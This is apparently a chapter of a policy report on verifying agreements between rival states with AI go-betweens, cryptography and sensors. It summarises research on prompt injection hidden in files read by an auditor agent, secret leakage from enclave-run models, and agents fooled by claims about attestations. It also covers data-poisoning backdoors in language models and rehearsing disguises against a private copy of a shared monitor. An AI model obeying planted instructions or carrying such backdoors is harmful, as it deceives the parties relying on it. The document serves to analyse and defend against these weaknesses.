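One government may also learn of a weakness in a signature scheme before its rivals do. Chinese or Russian officials might wonder whether the United States could forge signatures that everyone else still considered secure, and American assurances might not satisfy them.

The US government approved two signature standards in 2024, one based on lattice problems and the other on hash functions, so a weakness in the mathematics behind one would not necessarily affect the other.

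Rivals could therefore require two signatures based on unrelated mathematics on every reading, with each side choosing one of the schemes, so that a forger would have to break both. This extends Simmons's principle that each party should have to trust only what it has contributed. The signatures would add little data, since they are small compared with seismic recordings or infrared images.

The sensors would also need a way to adopt new schemes, perhaps at short notice and in remote places. But engineers who can update a sensor's signing program can also tamper with it, so both sides would have to inspect each update as carefully as they inspected the original equipment.

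## Prototypes of AI as a confidential go-between

Zero-knowledge methods suit warhead inspections because inspectors need to answer an exact question, whether two objects let neutrons through in the same way. Disputes between rivals often involve vaguer questions. Deciding whether a ship's captain ignored a warning may mean reading radio transcripts, radar logs and orders, and neither navy would hand those to the other. Some researchers have proposed letting an AI model read both sides' secrets and release only the answer. Others have built two prototypes, which they tested on public documents and code, not on state secrets.

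### A model in place of a trusted third party

Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues called the idea a "trusted capable model environment" in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (2025). The parties first agree on a model, a prompt, the inputs each may provide and the permitted outputs. For example, two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. They prompt the model to say "first" if the first millionaire's number is bigger and "second" otherwise. The system accepts only whole numbers of a fixed length and blocks any output except those two words.

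Shumailov and colleagues, who work at Google and Google DeepMind, set three requirements:

- **Statelessness.** The model keeps nothing from one use to the next, so it cannot reveal A's number to a later user.
- **Controlled information flow.** Data enter and leave only by agreed routes, and the parties can check that the system is using the agreed model, prompt and limits.
- **A trustworthy and capable model.** The model can do the task well enough to satisfy everyone involved.

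One hypothetical design is a chip with the model built permanently into it. The parties would X-ray the chip and compare it with the blueprints, enclose it in metal to block radio signals, and cut the power after each use to wipe its memory. Nobody has built such a chip. Secure enclaves could be used instead, but in early 2025 Shumailov and colleagues thought the enclave features of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips protected data in memory too weakly, so operators would have had to isolate the machines and restart them between uses.

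They also admit that their guarantees are "heuristic" and therefore weaker than those of cryptography. Better engineering can only partly fix this, because a cryptographic proof shows that a result matches a precisely defined calculation, and no such definition exists for "ignored a warning". They also assume that someone has vetted the model for backdoors, although no practical test can rule out every kind.

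Two cryptographic methods offer stronger guarantees for narrower questions. In multi-party computation, several parties calculate a result from their separate secrets without revealing those secrets to one another. In one version, one party encrypts every step of the calculation and another works through the encrypted steps. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party holds all the secret data and proves something about the data without revealing them. Two navies that each hold half of the evidence therefore could not settle a dispute with such a proof alone.

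| | Multi-party computation | Zero-knowledge proof | AI go-between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the secrets | Each party holds some | One party holds them all | Either |
| Suitable questions | Exactly defined calculations | Exactly defined calculations | Questions in ordinary language |
| What the parties must trust | Mathematics and, in some versions, that certain parties do not collude | Mathematics | The model and the computer running it |
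| What drives the cost | Number of steps in the calculation | Number of steps in the calculation | How much the model reads and writes |

In principle, the parties could run a language model inside a multi-party computation instead of an enclave, but speed is an obstacle. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) cites a system that takes about five minutes per token (a word or piece of a word) for a model with 7 billion parameters. At that rate, a 200-word explanation would take almost a day. A one-word verdict would be much quicker, though the model would still need time to read the evidence.

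Proofs about language models have become more practical. *Sable* (2026) describes proofs that a model with public weights produced a given output. An ordinary processor core can check one in 19 to 56 seconds. But the proofs are not zero-knowledge, so they would not keep a navy's logs secret.

Shumailov and colleagues ran one small experiment. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, a thousand random networks with each point in one of three colours, and asked whether any two linked points shared a colour. The model was right only 35 per cent of the time. It accepted 14 per cent of the valid colourings, and 83 per cent of the colourings it accepted were valid. These figures imply that almost three quarters of all the colourings were valid, so the model's approval added little information.

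Today's models are far stronger, so the score is out of date. The model was also more reliable at writing a program to check the colouring than at checking it directly, an incidental observation that has lasted better than the score. If a question has an exact answer, the two sides should use an ordinary program that both can read, and keep the AI model for evidence that no simple program can interpret.

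### How Agentic Witnessing works

*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) presents a prototype for cases where only one side has secrets. Rowstron works at ARIA, a British government research agency. The prover owns the confidential files, and the verifier wants to know something about them. The auditor, an AI agent meant to run inside an enclave, acts as the go-between.

1. The prover signs a ticket that sets the session's limits, such as 40 questions from the verifier and 50 requests for files or searches per question.
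2. The auditor starts up and produces an attestation. The prover and the verifier both check that it is running the published program.
3. The prover hashes every file and gives the auditor the list of hashes. If the prover later swaps a file, its hash will not match and the auditor will end the session.
4. The verifier asks a question, and the auditor lists, searches and reads the prover's files to answer it.
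5. The auditor replies "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", and a simple filter blocks anything else. The verifier gets no explanation.
6. At the end, the auditor writes a full account of its reasoning and encrypts it so that only the prover can read it.

The prover and the auditor also keep a running hash of everything they exchange. After each request and reply, both calculate:

new hash = hash(previous hash, request, reply)

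Changing an early reply would change every later hash. Because both parties sign the hashes as they go, neither can later deny what it sent. Rowstron used two formal checking tools on the message exchange to confirm that an attacker could not forge this record or replay an old one. The tools did not check the quality of the auditor's judgement.

A dishonest prover can try to manipulate that judgement by hiding an instruction in a file, such as a comment telling the auditor to ignore errors. Rowstron accepts that the auditor has to read such text and may obey it. But the instruction becomes part of the signed record, so the prover risks being exposed later.

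This deterrent would be much weaker between states. The prover keeps the full record, and the verifier holds only hashes and a report it cannot decrypt. A court could order a company to open its records, but no court could reliably make Russia or the United States do so. A treaty version would need to place a copy of the full record with someone outside the prover's control, perhaps split among several states so that none could read it alone.

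### What 80 bits can give away

A verifier that cannot see the files can still learn about them from the answers. It could ask whether the first digit of a secret key is 1, then the second, and so on. Rowstron limits this by limiting the number of questions. If there are *K* questions and *n* possible answers to each, then:

leakage ≤ K × log₂(n)

Each question has four possible answers, so each answer gives the verifier at most two bits of information, and 40 answers give it at most 80 bits.

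The limit applies to a single session. With a session every day, it grows quickly:

| Period | Questions | Most that the answers can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 40 | 80 bits |
| Four days | 160 | 320 bits, enough for a typical 256-bit encryption key |
| One year | 14,600 | 29,200 bits, or about 3.7 kilobytes |

A year of answers is still far too little to copy a database or an AI model, but military secrets can be very short. Suppose a submarine is somewhere in a square of ocean 1,000 kilometres on each side. The square contains a million cells one kilometre wide, and each yes-or-no question can halve the number that remain. Twenty questions, or half of one session, are enough to find the right cell.

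Rowstron suggests an extension in which the prover approves each question in advance. This would prevent a verifier from asking directly where a submarine is, but the verifier could still infer secrets by combining many innocent answers. In Daley's example, routine compliance reports reveal the pace of a laboratory's experiments, especially when read alongside satellite images and records of power use.

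The 80-bit figure also leaves out timing. If the verifier can tell eight response times apart, and these times depend on the files, each answer carries up to three extra bits and the limit for a session rises to 200 bits. Rowstron proposes making every answer take the same time, perhaps 20 minutes, but did not build this. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a zero-knowledge design for commercial AI services, lists what it would still reveal, including response timing and the number of tokens the model used in hidden reasoning. A shared monitor should come with a similar list so that the host can decide whether it can tolerate each item.

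Daley also cites research on minimal disclosure that measured and reduced leakage, but only in six bounded verification tasks. An attacker with years of answers and its own intelligence sources would have much more information than those tasks provided.

### Twenty-one code repositories

Rowstron tested the system on 21 computer science papers with published code, treating the code as secret. The verifier had to find out whether the code did what the paper described, whether it had produced the paper's results, whether it was complete and tested, whether it was of prototype or production quality, and whether its cryptography was correct. The verifier, also an AI agent, broke each topic into true-or-false questions.

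The 21 audits each took 20 to 85 minutes and 23 to 54 questions. If each audit had to fit in a single session, a limit of 40 questions would have stopped seven of them before they finished.

On the first two topics, the system answered "yes" 37 times out of 42. Rowstron checked the other five answers and judged them correct. One repository, for example, lacked the operating system changes that its paper described. Rowstron then repeated the audits, giving the verifier the wrong paper, chosen at random, and all 42 answers were "no".

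Telling a paper from an unrelated one is fairly easy, however, and a state trying to cheat would submit data that were almost right. Rowstron got better evidence of the system's ability when he used it on a draft of his own paper. The auditor detected that the code did not yet contain the limits on questions that the draft described.

With the wrong papers, the system also changed answers that should have stayed the same. The last three topics concern only the code, which had not changed, yet 18 of those 63 answers (29 per cent) did. Rowstron describes the share as less than 20 per cent, which is true only if all 105 answers are counted. Eight of the changes were in answers about cryptography. For one project, NanoFlow, the system first reported that the cryptography was faulty and then that it was correct, although Gemini CLI, a Google coding tool with full access to the files, found no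 cryptography there.

Rowstron attributes the changes to borderline cases and suggests reporting probabilities instead of one word. Probabilities would show a government how uncertain a verdict is, but they would also leak more information. A scale with 16 levels carries up to four bits per answer, twice the original amount. In a dispute between rivals, borderline cases are also the most likely to reach the monitor. A government that lost could challenge the verdict just by showing that an irrelevant document had changed it.

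Gemini CLI agreed with all 42 answers on the first two topics and disagreed with 11 of the other 63. This comparison is only a partial check because the auditor also used a Gemini model, so the two may make the same mistakes.

The experiment also did not test whether the system keeps information confidential. Rowstron's desktop processor lacked the necessary enclave, so he simulated both the enclave and its attestation. The auditor sent what it read to Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a commercial model running on Google's computers, so Google could have read the files even though the verifier could not. The design also allows a smaller model to run inside the enclave, but Rowstron did not evaluate that version on the repositories.

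### Leakage on real enclave hardware

Duddu and He filled much of this gap in September 2026. They ran three small open models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100 chip with their enclave features on. The models answered questions about a private document, found categories shared by several private lists, and searched a private database.

The enclave kept outsiders from reading the data in memory, but it did nothing to stop a model from putting a secret in its answer. Duddu and He therefore wrote prompts designed to extract secrets and added two defences. They trained each model while disturbing its internal signals in the ways most likely to make it leak, until it learned to resist. They also had a separate model inspect every answer and trigger a rewrite if it revealed something sensitive, even in other words. The results for questions about a document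 were:

| Model | Hostile prompts that extracted a secret, without defences | With both defences | Accuracy score without defences | With both defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 100% | 3% | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 1% | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 59% | 2% | 0.73 | 0.71 |

The accuracy score measures how closely a model's words match the correct answer, with 1 as a perfect match. Not all the losses were small. When Gemma had to compare private lists, its score fell from 0.78 to 0.64. The special training also made Gemma less secure in the database task, where the share of indirect requests that extracted a secret rose from 67 to 89 per cent. The inspecting model then cut that share to 5 per cent, so most of the protection came from checking the output.

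A leak rate of 2 per cent may be acceptable for a hospital, but a rival intelligence service would try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 2 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one leak in 100 attempts would be 87 per cent. Duddu and He also warn that their figures are a lower bound. The experiment counted only leaks of names, places, dates and contact details that an automatic tool had marked as sensitive, so it would not have counted a leak of a radar's maximum range.

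A model that can write freely may leak a secret even when it refuses to reveal it. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) describes giving eight models a secret number and demanding it 160 times. The models refused every time, but the researchers still measured leakage in their other outputs. Limiting a model to fixed answers avoids much of this risk.

The parties could also give the system less information. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025) found that more capable models could do their tasks with less private information, but even the best models had difficulty predicting how little they would need. So a navy's own officers would probably have to decide which parts of a log to remove, and the other side might suspect them of removing the incriminating part.

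Speed was less of a problem than with cryptography. Answering and inspecting took 10 to 12 seconds, or about 40 seconds if the system had to rewrite the answer. Producing attestations added about 0.1 per cent to the running time, after about a minute spent hashing the model at the start. A warning centre might accept those delays, though these models were reading short texts, not streams of sensor data.

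Searching a database took much more computation, because an observer who sees which records the computer reads can guess the question. Duddu and He made the system read every record each time, which cut an observer's success in guessing the relevant record from 63 to 5 per cent. They consider this impractical above 100,000 records. A radar that stored one record a second would reach that number in 28 hours.

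### Agents that misjudge an attestation

In some proposals, each side sends its own AI agent into the enclave to negotiate, and the agent, which knows its side's secrets, has to decide how much to reveal. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) tested whether agents make that decision sensibly. An agent representing an inventor answered questions from an investor's agent. The inventor's agent believed it might be in an enclave that would delete everything if they reached no deal. A separate model scored how much of the invention each reply revealed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

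Bottazzi and Park tried ten models on ten inventions in four situations, five times each, for 2,000 runs in all. The average scores were:

| What the agent learned about its surroundings | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It is not in an enclave | 0.30 |
| It is in an enclave, with no proof | 0.45 |
| It is in an enclave, and the attestation passed | 0.47 |
| It is in an enclave, but the attestation failed | 0.09 |

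An unsupported statement raised disclosure by almost half. A passing attestation added very little to that on average, but its effect varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 more than doubled its disclosure when the attestation passed, while GPT-4o disclosed about 71 per cent less. A failed attestation made all ten models disclose less.

For rival states, both kinds of error matter. B could get secrets out of A's agent just by telling it that the room was secure. B could also silence the agent by making a genuine attestation fail, perhaps in the middle of a crisis. It would be safer to have an ordinary program check the attestation's signature and unlock A's files only if it was valid, so that nothing anyone told the agent would affect the result.

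This experiment used no real enclaves or attestations, only messages describing them to the models. Bottazzi and Park also assume that revealing more shows greater confidence in the enclave, but a cautious agent might hold back for other reasons. In an earlier trial, they let AI players of the board game Diplomacy negotiate in confidence. The players formed fewer and weaker alliances, though the researchers had expected more.

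### Radar logs from a naval incident

A simple treaty could use these ideas to investigate incidents at sea. Suppose a destroyer from A and a frigate from B pass within 300 metres of each other, and each government says the other's captain turned towards its ship. Their radar logs could show what happened, but they would also show how far and how accurately each radar can see. The governments have agreed in advance that a shared model will read the logs and give one of four answers:

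- A's ship caused the close approach.
- B's ship caused it.
- Both ships contributed.
- The logs do not settle it.

Within an hour of the incident, each side gives the other a hash of its log, so neither can later change its log to suit the other's public statements. Both then load their logs into the shared computer, which checks them against the hashes and runs the agreed model once, with the agreed prompt. Both governments receive the answer at the same time, and the computer erases the logs.

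Each log contains the path of the navy's own ship and a radar track of the other ship, so the model can compare two records of each ship's movements. If A's radar recorded the frigate turning left at 10:04 and the frigate's own log shows the same turn, the governments have good reason to accept that the turn happened.

The answer reveals at most two bits. This limit depends on the rule of one run per incident. Without that rule, B could submit slightly different versions of its log and see when the answer changed. Ten attempts could reveal up to 20 bits about A's log, perhaps enough to estimate how precisely A's radar measures distance.

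Much of this task does not need AI. An ordinary program or a multi-party computation could calculate how close the two ships came, and with stronger guarantees. A language model would be more useful for the radio recordings, for instance to judge whether the frigate's crew had understood a warning in a foreign language. The governments should also agree on a fixed prompt long before any incident, when neither knows which wording would favour its own side.

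Ships' logs can conflict even if nobody has falsified them. A ship travelling at 30 knots covers about 300 metres in 20 seconds, so a 20-second difference between two ships' clocks could make a near miss look like a safe passage. The model would need to correct for such errors or report that the logs are inconclusive.

### False logs and a hostile state

Suppose that B's captain was at fault and B alters its log before hashing it. The hash, the enclave and the model all work correctly, but the two logs contradict each other, so the model's output is that the evidence is inconclusive. The model can identify the guilty side with confidence only if that side submits evidence against itself. If guilty governments falsified their logs 80 per cent of the time, the system would identify at most 20 per cent of them, however capable the model was.

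A still knows that its own log is honest, so a large contradiction would suggest to A that B lied or an instrument failed. Other governments could not tell which side to believe, so the system would be more useful for privately reassuring two governments that both want the truth than for proving a case to others.

Most of these designs do not address whether the logs a model reads are true. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make agreements on AI credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. Even if that is right, a secret log can still be false. Rowstron's hashes and Duddu and He's attestations identify the file that the model read, but they cannot show that its contents were true.

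An outside source could help, such as a satellite company whose radar images show where both ships were. But asking about a particular time and place reveals what the log contains. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that zero-knowledge checking is impossible in general when the result depends on consulting an outside source, but possible if the source signs its answers. A could obtain a signed satellite reading and prove to B that its log matched, without showing B the log or the reading. The satellite company would still learn what A had asked about, and both governments would have to trust it to sign only genuine readings. An American company would not satisfy China, but A and B could require matching readings from companies in two or three countries.

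None of the prototypes has faced an attacker with a state's resources. Duddu and He assume that everyone trusts the chip makers, and they exclude attacks that infer secrets from a chip's power use or other physical signals. A state with the computer on its territory could spend months on such attacks, and the chip maker's home state could demand the company's signing keys. If each side repeated the calculation on its own chips, as in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, they would not have to rely on one chip maker.

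Even with better hardware, a state could practise on its own copy of the model, as a host could with the warhead-checking network from Beijing. B could test thousands of false logs against its best guess of what A's log contained, then submit the one most likely to make the model blame A. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that open models make this easier. Keeping the model secret from both governments would make it harder, but they would have to accept verdicts from a model that neither had examined.

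## Experiments and field reports on deceiving monitors

Besides falsifying logs, a state can deceive a monitor by jamming a sensor, disguising what the sensor sees, forging its pictures or corrupting the examples from which an AI model learns. The best field evidence on jamming comes from an international mission in Ukraine, while most of the evidence on deceiving AI comes from laboratories. Sharing an AI monitor adds a danger, because a state that wanted to deceive it might have its own copy to practise on.

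### Jammed drones over eastern Ukraine

In 2014 the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) sent unarmed civilian monitors to Ukraine. The OSCE decides by consensus, and Russia and Ukraine are both members, so both had agreed to the mission. From October 2014 the mission flew long-range drones over both sides of the line between government and Russian-backed forces, especially at night and in places its patrols could not reach.

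An OSCE long-range drone disappeared in October 2018 while recording the movement of Russian military equipment, according to DefenseMirror's *OSCE Long-range Drone Goes Missing in Donetsk Region* (2018). For about 35 minutes beforehand it had met intermittent interference, which the OSCE assessed as jamming. By spring 2021 such interference was routine. OSCE's *Spot Report 6/2021* (2021) reports that over two months 62.5 per cent of long-range flights met GPS interference, three quarters of them more than once. On 6 April 2021 jamming prevented a take-off for the first time since the flights began, affecting both of the drone's GPS receivers.

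On 29 June another drone lost control while landing and crashed about 4 kilometres from its base. The monitors recovered its camera pod and GPS tracker, but interference kept two small drones they sent from reaching the site. The monitors could not identify the precise source of the interference and had seen jamming equipment on both sides of the line (OSCE, 2021). The source could have been anywhere within tens of kilometres, and the base was only about 25 kilometres from the line. Ukrinform's *Tsymbaliuk urges Russia to stop supplying jammers to occupied areas* reported that Ukraine's envoy in Vienna nevertheless responded by telling Russia to stop supplying jammers.

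The mission could still establish a good deal despite jamming. In two weeks of early 2021, its drones met probable jamming 33 times, yet it recorded 1,697 ceasefire violations, according to Ukrinform's *OSCE SMM's freedom of movement restricted 22 times over past two weeks* (2021). On 19 February that year, a long-range drone met jamming over separatist-held territory. The next day, a patrol elsewhere in that territory saw 21 rocket launchers that should have been further back, according to Ukrinform's *OSCE SMM records 21 multiple launch rocket systems in unoccupied Luhansk region*. Patrols were useful because they could observe by eye when GPS was jammed, but armed men could stop them. Monitors on the ground met 22 restrictions in the same two weeks, all but one in separatist-held areas, where the drones mattered most.

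### Ships and aircraft in the wrong place

The European Space Agency's *No signal left behind* (2026) explains that jamming drowns out satellite-navigation signals, while spoofing fakes them. A jammed receiver usually shows that something is wrong, but a spoofed one can report a false position with no warning.

Both have become common. The agency cites a report that malicious interference affected more than 10,000 ships in the second quarter of 2025, eight times as many as in the first. Figures for aircraft vary widely by source. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, recorded 36,253 interference events in the 21 months to September 2024, while a separate workgroup estimated that spoofing affected 41,000 flights in a single month, according to EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows*.

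Public maps of GPS interference rely on aircraft broadcasts (Barodzka, 2026, *ADS-B Data Analysis for GNSS Interference Mapping*). They show where aircraft had trouble, which may be far from the transmitter, and they show nothing where no aircraft fly. Outsiders can sometimes identify the source. Researchers in Texas and at Stanford traced one powerful source of interference to Russian satellites, according to *Russia Has Been Jamming GPS from Space Since 2019* (Goward, 2026), though its title suggests the interference had been going on for years. A delay that long might be acceptable in a treaty dispute but not in a crisis.

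Spoofing could also affect a stationary monitor, because many seismic stations set their clocks by satellite. If a wave travels at 8 kilometres a second, a clock error of one second puts the source about 8 kilometres too near or too far. If a dozen stations record an event, the error can be detected because the faulty station will disagree with the rest, but there is no such check when only one station has a usable signal, as with the alleged Chinese test. A good local clock is an inexpensive remedy, and both sides can inspect it.

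### Forged satellite pictures

Deception in the 2026 war between Iran and the alliance of Israel and the United States included decoy targets and satellite images altered with AI, according to Ynet's *לא רק טילים ומטוסים* (2026), an Israeli news report. In *GDD* (2026), Arndt, Dias and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States tested how well software can detect forged images like these. They assembled 18,410 aerial and satellite images, some real, some wholly generated and some partly altered, and trained five detectors to tell real images from generated ones. They then tested the detectors on new images from sources in the training data, on images from generators absent from that data, and finally on a set in which both the generators and the sources of real images were absent from it.

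| Detector | Accuracy, everything familiar | Accuracy, new generators | Accuracy, new generators and new real sources | Real images wrongly flagged in the last test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 99% | 89% | 81% | 18% |
| DINOv3-sup | 99% | 85% | 82% | 7% |
| Co-Spy | 95% | 86% | 69% | 46% |
| SimLBR | 94% | 85% | 79% | 21% |
| UnivFD | 65% | 63% | 70% | 32% |

A forger chooses which image generator to use, so the harder tests are the relevant ones. In the last of these, DINOv3-sup had the best overall accuracy and caught 72 per cent of the fakes. If ten in every 1,000 images were forged, it would catch about seven and wrongly flag about 69 real ones, so roughly nine in ten of its warnings would be false.

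A detector's high score on older collections of forgeries is a poor guide to how well it will do on others. *Deepfake Geography* (2025) describes a detector trained on two of these older collections together. Arndt and colleagues found that detectors trained on just one of the two averaged only 60 or 64 per cent accuracy on other collections, where guessing would score 50. Partial edits are also hard to find. A program that looks for altered areas scored 0.95 out of 1 on the collection it was trained on, but 0.27 on the collection made by Arndt and colleagues.

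A shared monitor could avoid much of this by having each camera digitally sign its images. Forgery detectors would then matter mainly for pictures from other sources, which governments and newspapers will also see in a crisis. A state can also dismiss a genuine picture from those sources as fake. Alimardani and Rigot (2026), in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*, warn that generative AI offers every side in a war a way to replace documented facts with permanent doubt. Their article opens with the American strikes that hit a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. A detector that wrongly flags even 7 per cent of real images would give a state some technical grounds for calling a genuine picture fake.

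### Disguises that fool a classifier

Signatures do not help if the picture is genuine but the scene in it has been arranged to mislead. An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model misclassify it. In *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), adversarial examples made to mislead one satellite-image classifier also misled unfamiliar classifiers up to 83.74 per cent of the time. But these tests altered the images directly. Someone who cannot do that has to alter the scene, which is harder.

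Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, simulated this for imaging radar by adding reflectors around a vehicle and testing a classifier whose workings they fully knew. The classifier misidentified the vehicle 69.1 per cent of the time when a computer chose the reflectors' arrangement and 7.4 per cent when the arrangement was random, so clutter alone did not explain the errors. When the attacker knew exactly where the radar would be, the rate reached 99.2 per cent. This is a reason to keep the satellites' viewing times secret, as Morić and Korda suggest, although a host that has to open a silo on cue will learn some of those times.

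Lemeire and colleagues note that nobody has physically demonstrated such an attack on imaging radar. *SRAW-Attack* (2026) adds that radar images contain relatively little information, so changes strong enough to work are also easier to see. But people may still miss these changes because they find radar images hard to interpret.

Researchers have tested printed patterns against ordinary cameras outdoors, with mixed results. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) designed patterns to hide cars from a detector, assuming full knowledge of the detector. Patterns on the ground around the car worked best on a computer, but patterns on the roof worked best outdoors, where they cut the detector's confidence to between 20 and 34 per cent of its usual level. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*,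 Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) designed a decal using only colours that their printer could reproduce. It had a success rate of about 12 per cent in simulation and no detectable effect in real photographs, but the test with photographs was inconclusive because it could not exclude a success rate as high as 13.3 per cent.

Satellites are harder to fool than the low-flying cameras in these tests. The roof pattern that Woo and Lee printed measured about 119 by 84 centimetres. In the sharpest ordinary commercial satellite images, it would cover about four pixels by three, which leaves little room for a pattern. A missile silo or a bomber has space for a larger pattern, but analysts look closely at such objects.

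### How few poisoned documents are enough

An attacker who can alter the training data does not need to disguise anything in the field in advance. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested how much poisoned text it takes to plant a backdoor in a language model. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text, which taught a model to write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared.

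One hundred poisoned documents were too few to create a working backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size tested, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needed a fixed share of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison. If an attacker instead needs a fixed number of documents, adding clean data gives little protection. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also made little difference when the team gave finished models extra training.

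Gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach. Souly and colleagues say that they explored only a narrow set of backdoors and did not test whether these survive the later training that turns a raw model into a product. Later work gives conflicting answers:

- In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean later training deactivated a backdoor that the researchers had planted one stage earlier.
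- In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), clean training cut a backdoor's success rate from 100 per cent to 40 per cent in one model and 49 per cent in a smaller one. A backdoor designed to last kept rates of 80 and 74 per cent.
- Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a harmful action that survived three stages of clean training. In their largest model, with 4 billion parameters, 92.7 per cent of triggering prompts produced the action at least once in 32 attempts. The figure was 13.1 per cent in their smallest model, and only 10.5 per cent in the largest one with a different kind of trigger.

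On ordinary benchmarks, the 4-billion-parameter models scored 58.5 per cent with the poison and 58.3 per cent without it, so the benchmarks did not reveal the poisoning. This is the most worrying result for anyone who plans to approve a monitor by testing it. In that experiment, Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1 per cent of the training text, much more than the 250 documents contained, but some effect remained at 0.0005 per cent, which is about the same amount of text as in those documents.

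All these experiments used language models. A launch classifier would learn from far fewer examples, perhaps 10,000 recordings, and 250 bad ones would be 2.5 per cent of the total. People could check that many recordings one by one, which nobody can do with text from the whole internet.

A and B would both have to contribute recordings, because each has records of its own missiles that the other lacks, but each could properly check only its own. B might want the model to miss B's missiles, while A might want it to mistake B's harmless rockets for missiles and so supply a pretext. Either state could plant a backdoor without the other's knowledge, and the 2022 theorem implies that neither could count on a test to find it.

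*Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) describes defences that split the training data, train a separate model on each part and can guarantee that a limited number of bad examples won't change the result. Suppose 51 models vote, and 40 of them report a missile. Each poisoned recording is in only one part, so it can change only one vote, and B would need at least 15 of them to reverse the verdict. But the guarantee would not help if B supplied half the data, because B's recordings would then be in every part. Each model also learns from only about 2% of the examples, which is a serious loss when real examples are scarce.

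### Practising on a private copy

Even a model without a backdoor makes mistakes. Both states would want a copy of a shared monitor so that they could check it, but either could also use its copy to run simulated launches in private and record which ones the model misclassifies as harmless.

Suppose one disguise in 1,000 fools the model. Without a copy of the model, B would have to try its disguises on real launches and would need about 1,000 launches, on average, for one success. The monitor would record the failures. With a copy, B could test 10,000 disguises on its own computers without A knowing, and expect about ten successes. A could likewise search for harmless events in B that the model would report as missiles. The gap between 69.1 and 7.4 per cent in the radar simulation gives a rough idea of how much such a search can help.

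Older shared monitors have this weakness to a smaller degree. A state that studies a seismometer learns mainly to keep its explosion small or muffle it, and the other side's seismologists know that too. A neural network's mistakes may follow no predictable pattern, and a state that discovers such a mistake has good reason to keep it secret.

The two sides could keep the only copy of the model in a jointly guarded building and allow each other a limited number of logged tests. This would slow a search for its mistakes, but neither side could repeat the monitor's analysis at home. They could also replace the model often, so that B might no longer be able to exploit any mistakes it had found. However, each replacement would need a new inspection, and a new model trained on the same recordings could make many of the same mistakes.

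B's search depends on accurate simulations. B knows its own missiles well, but it may not know exactly how A's satellite would record them. Filtering the readings, as the plans for the Moscow centre required, therefore makes evasion harder, but it also makes alarms harder to believe.

### What the defences cost

There are several ways to protect a monitor whose model both sides possess, and each has a price.

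| Defence | Cost in trust | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Secret national models beside the shared one | A cannot show B why its secret model disagrees | Almost none, if they run at the same time |
| Several independently built models | Both sides must inspect every model and agree on how to combine the answers | Little, unless people have to settle a split vote |
| Different types of sensor | The host has more equipment to certify and more secrets at risk | Minutes, if one sensor detects a launch later than another |
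| Raw data for all parties | The rival learns what each sensor can and cannot detect | Little for computers, hours or days for analysts |
| Human review | Each side trusts its own reviewers more than the other's | From minutes to days |

Secret national models are the easiest to add, because no one has to negotiate them, and B cannot practise on a model it does not have. But disguises often work on more than one model. In the radar simulation, an arrangement designed against one classifier fooled a different one 76.9 per cent of the time, although the rate was much lower for other pairings and one model resisted better than the rest. The highest rate in the satellite-image experiments was 83.74 per cent. At that rate, a secret model would catch only about one in six of the disguises that fooled the shared model. A secret model also does little to calm a crisis. If A announces that its own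 model has detected a missile that the shared one missed, the claim will sound to B like something a government looking for a pretext would say.

Building several models independently helps only to the extent that their mistakes differ. The benefit also depends on how many models must agree to raise an alarm. If any one of three can raise it, a disguise has to fool all three, but there may be up to three times as many false alarms as with one model. Requiring two to agree reduces false alarms, but a disguise then has to fool only two.

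Combining different types of sensor offers the best protection, because a disguise then has to work on several physical signals at once. A printed pattern that confuses a camera does not change a missile's heat or radar echo. The OSCE's patrols and drones complemented each other in the same way. However, waiting for a second sensor causes delay, because ground radar detects a missile later than a satellite does, when some of the few available minutes have already passed.

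Most of the other defences require raw data, because national models and human analysts need it to examine. Human reviewers would also notice some disguises at once, such as a garish pattern on a truck roof whose only purpose is to confuse a computer.

Rivals could use all five for incident detection, because they have days to argue. For early warning, the practical choices are to run secret models in parallel and to use any second sensor that reports in time, with a person looking briefly at both.

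### From one image to a whole network

Laboratory studies usually measure how often an altered image fools a single model. A state hiding a launch would have to fool every sensor that might detect it, on the first attempt and whatever the weather. If a disguise had an independent 69.1 per cent chance of working on each image, it would work on all of five images only about 16 per cent of the time. The chance would be higher if the same model interpreted all five, because a disguise that fools it on one image may well fool it on the others.

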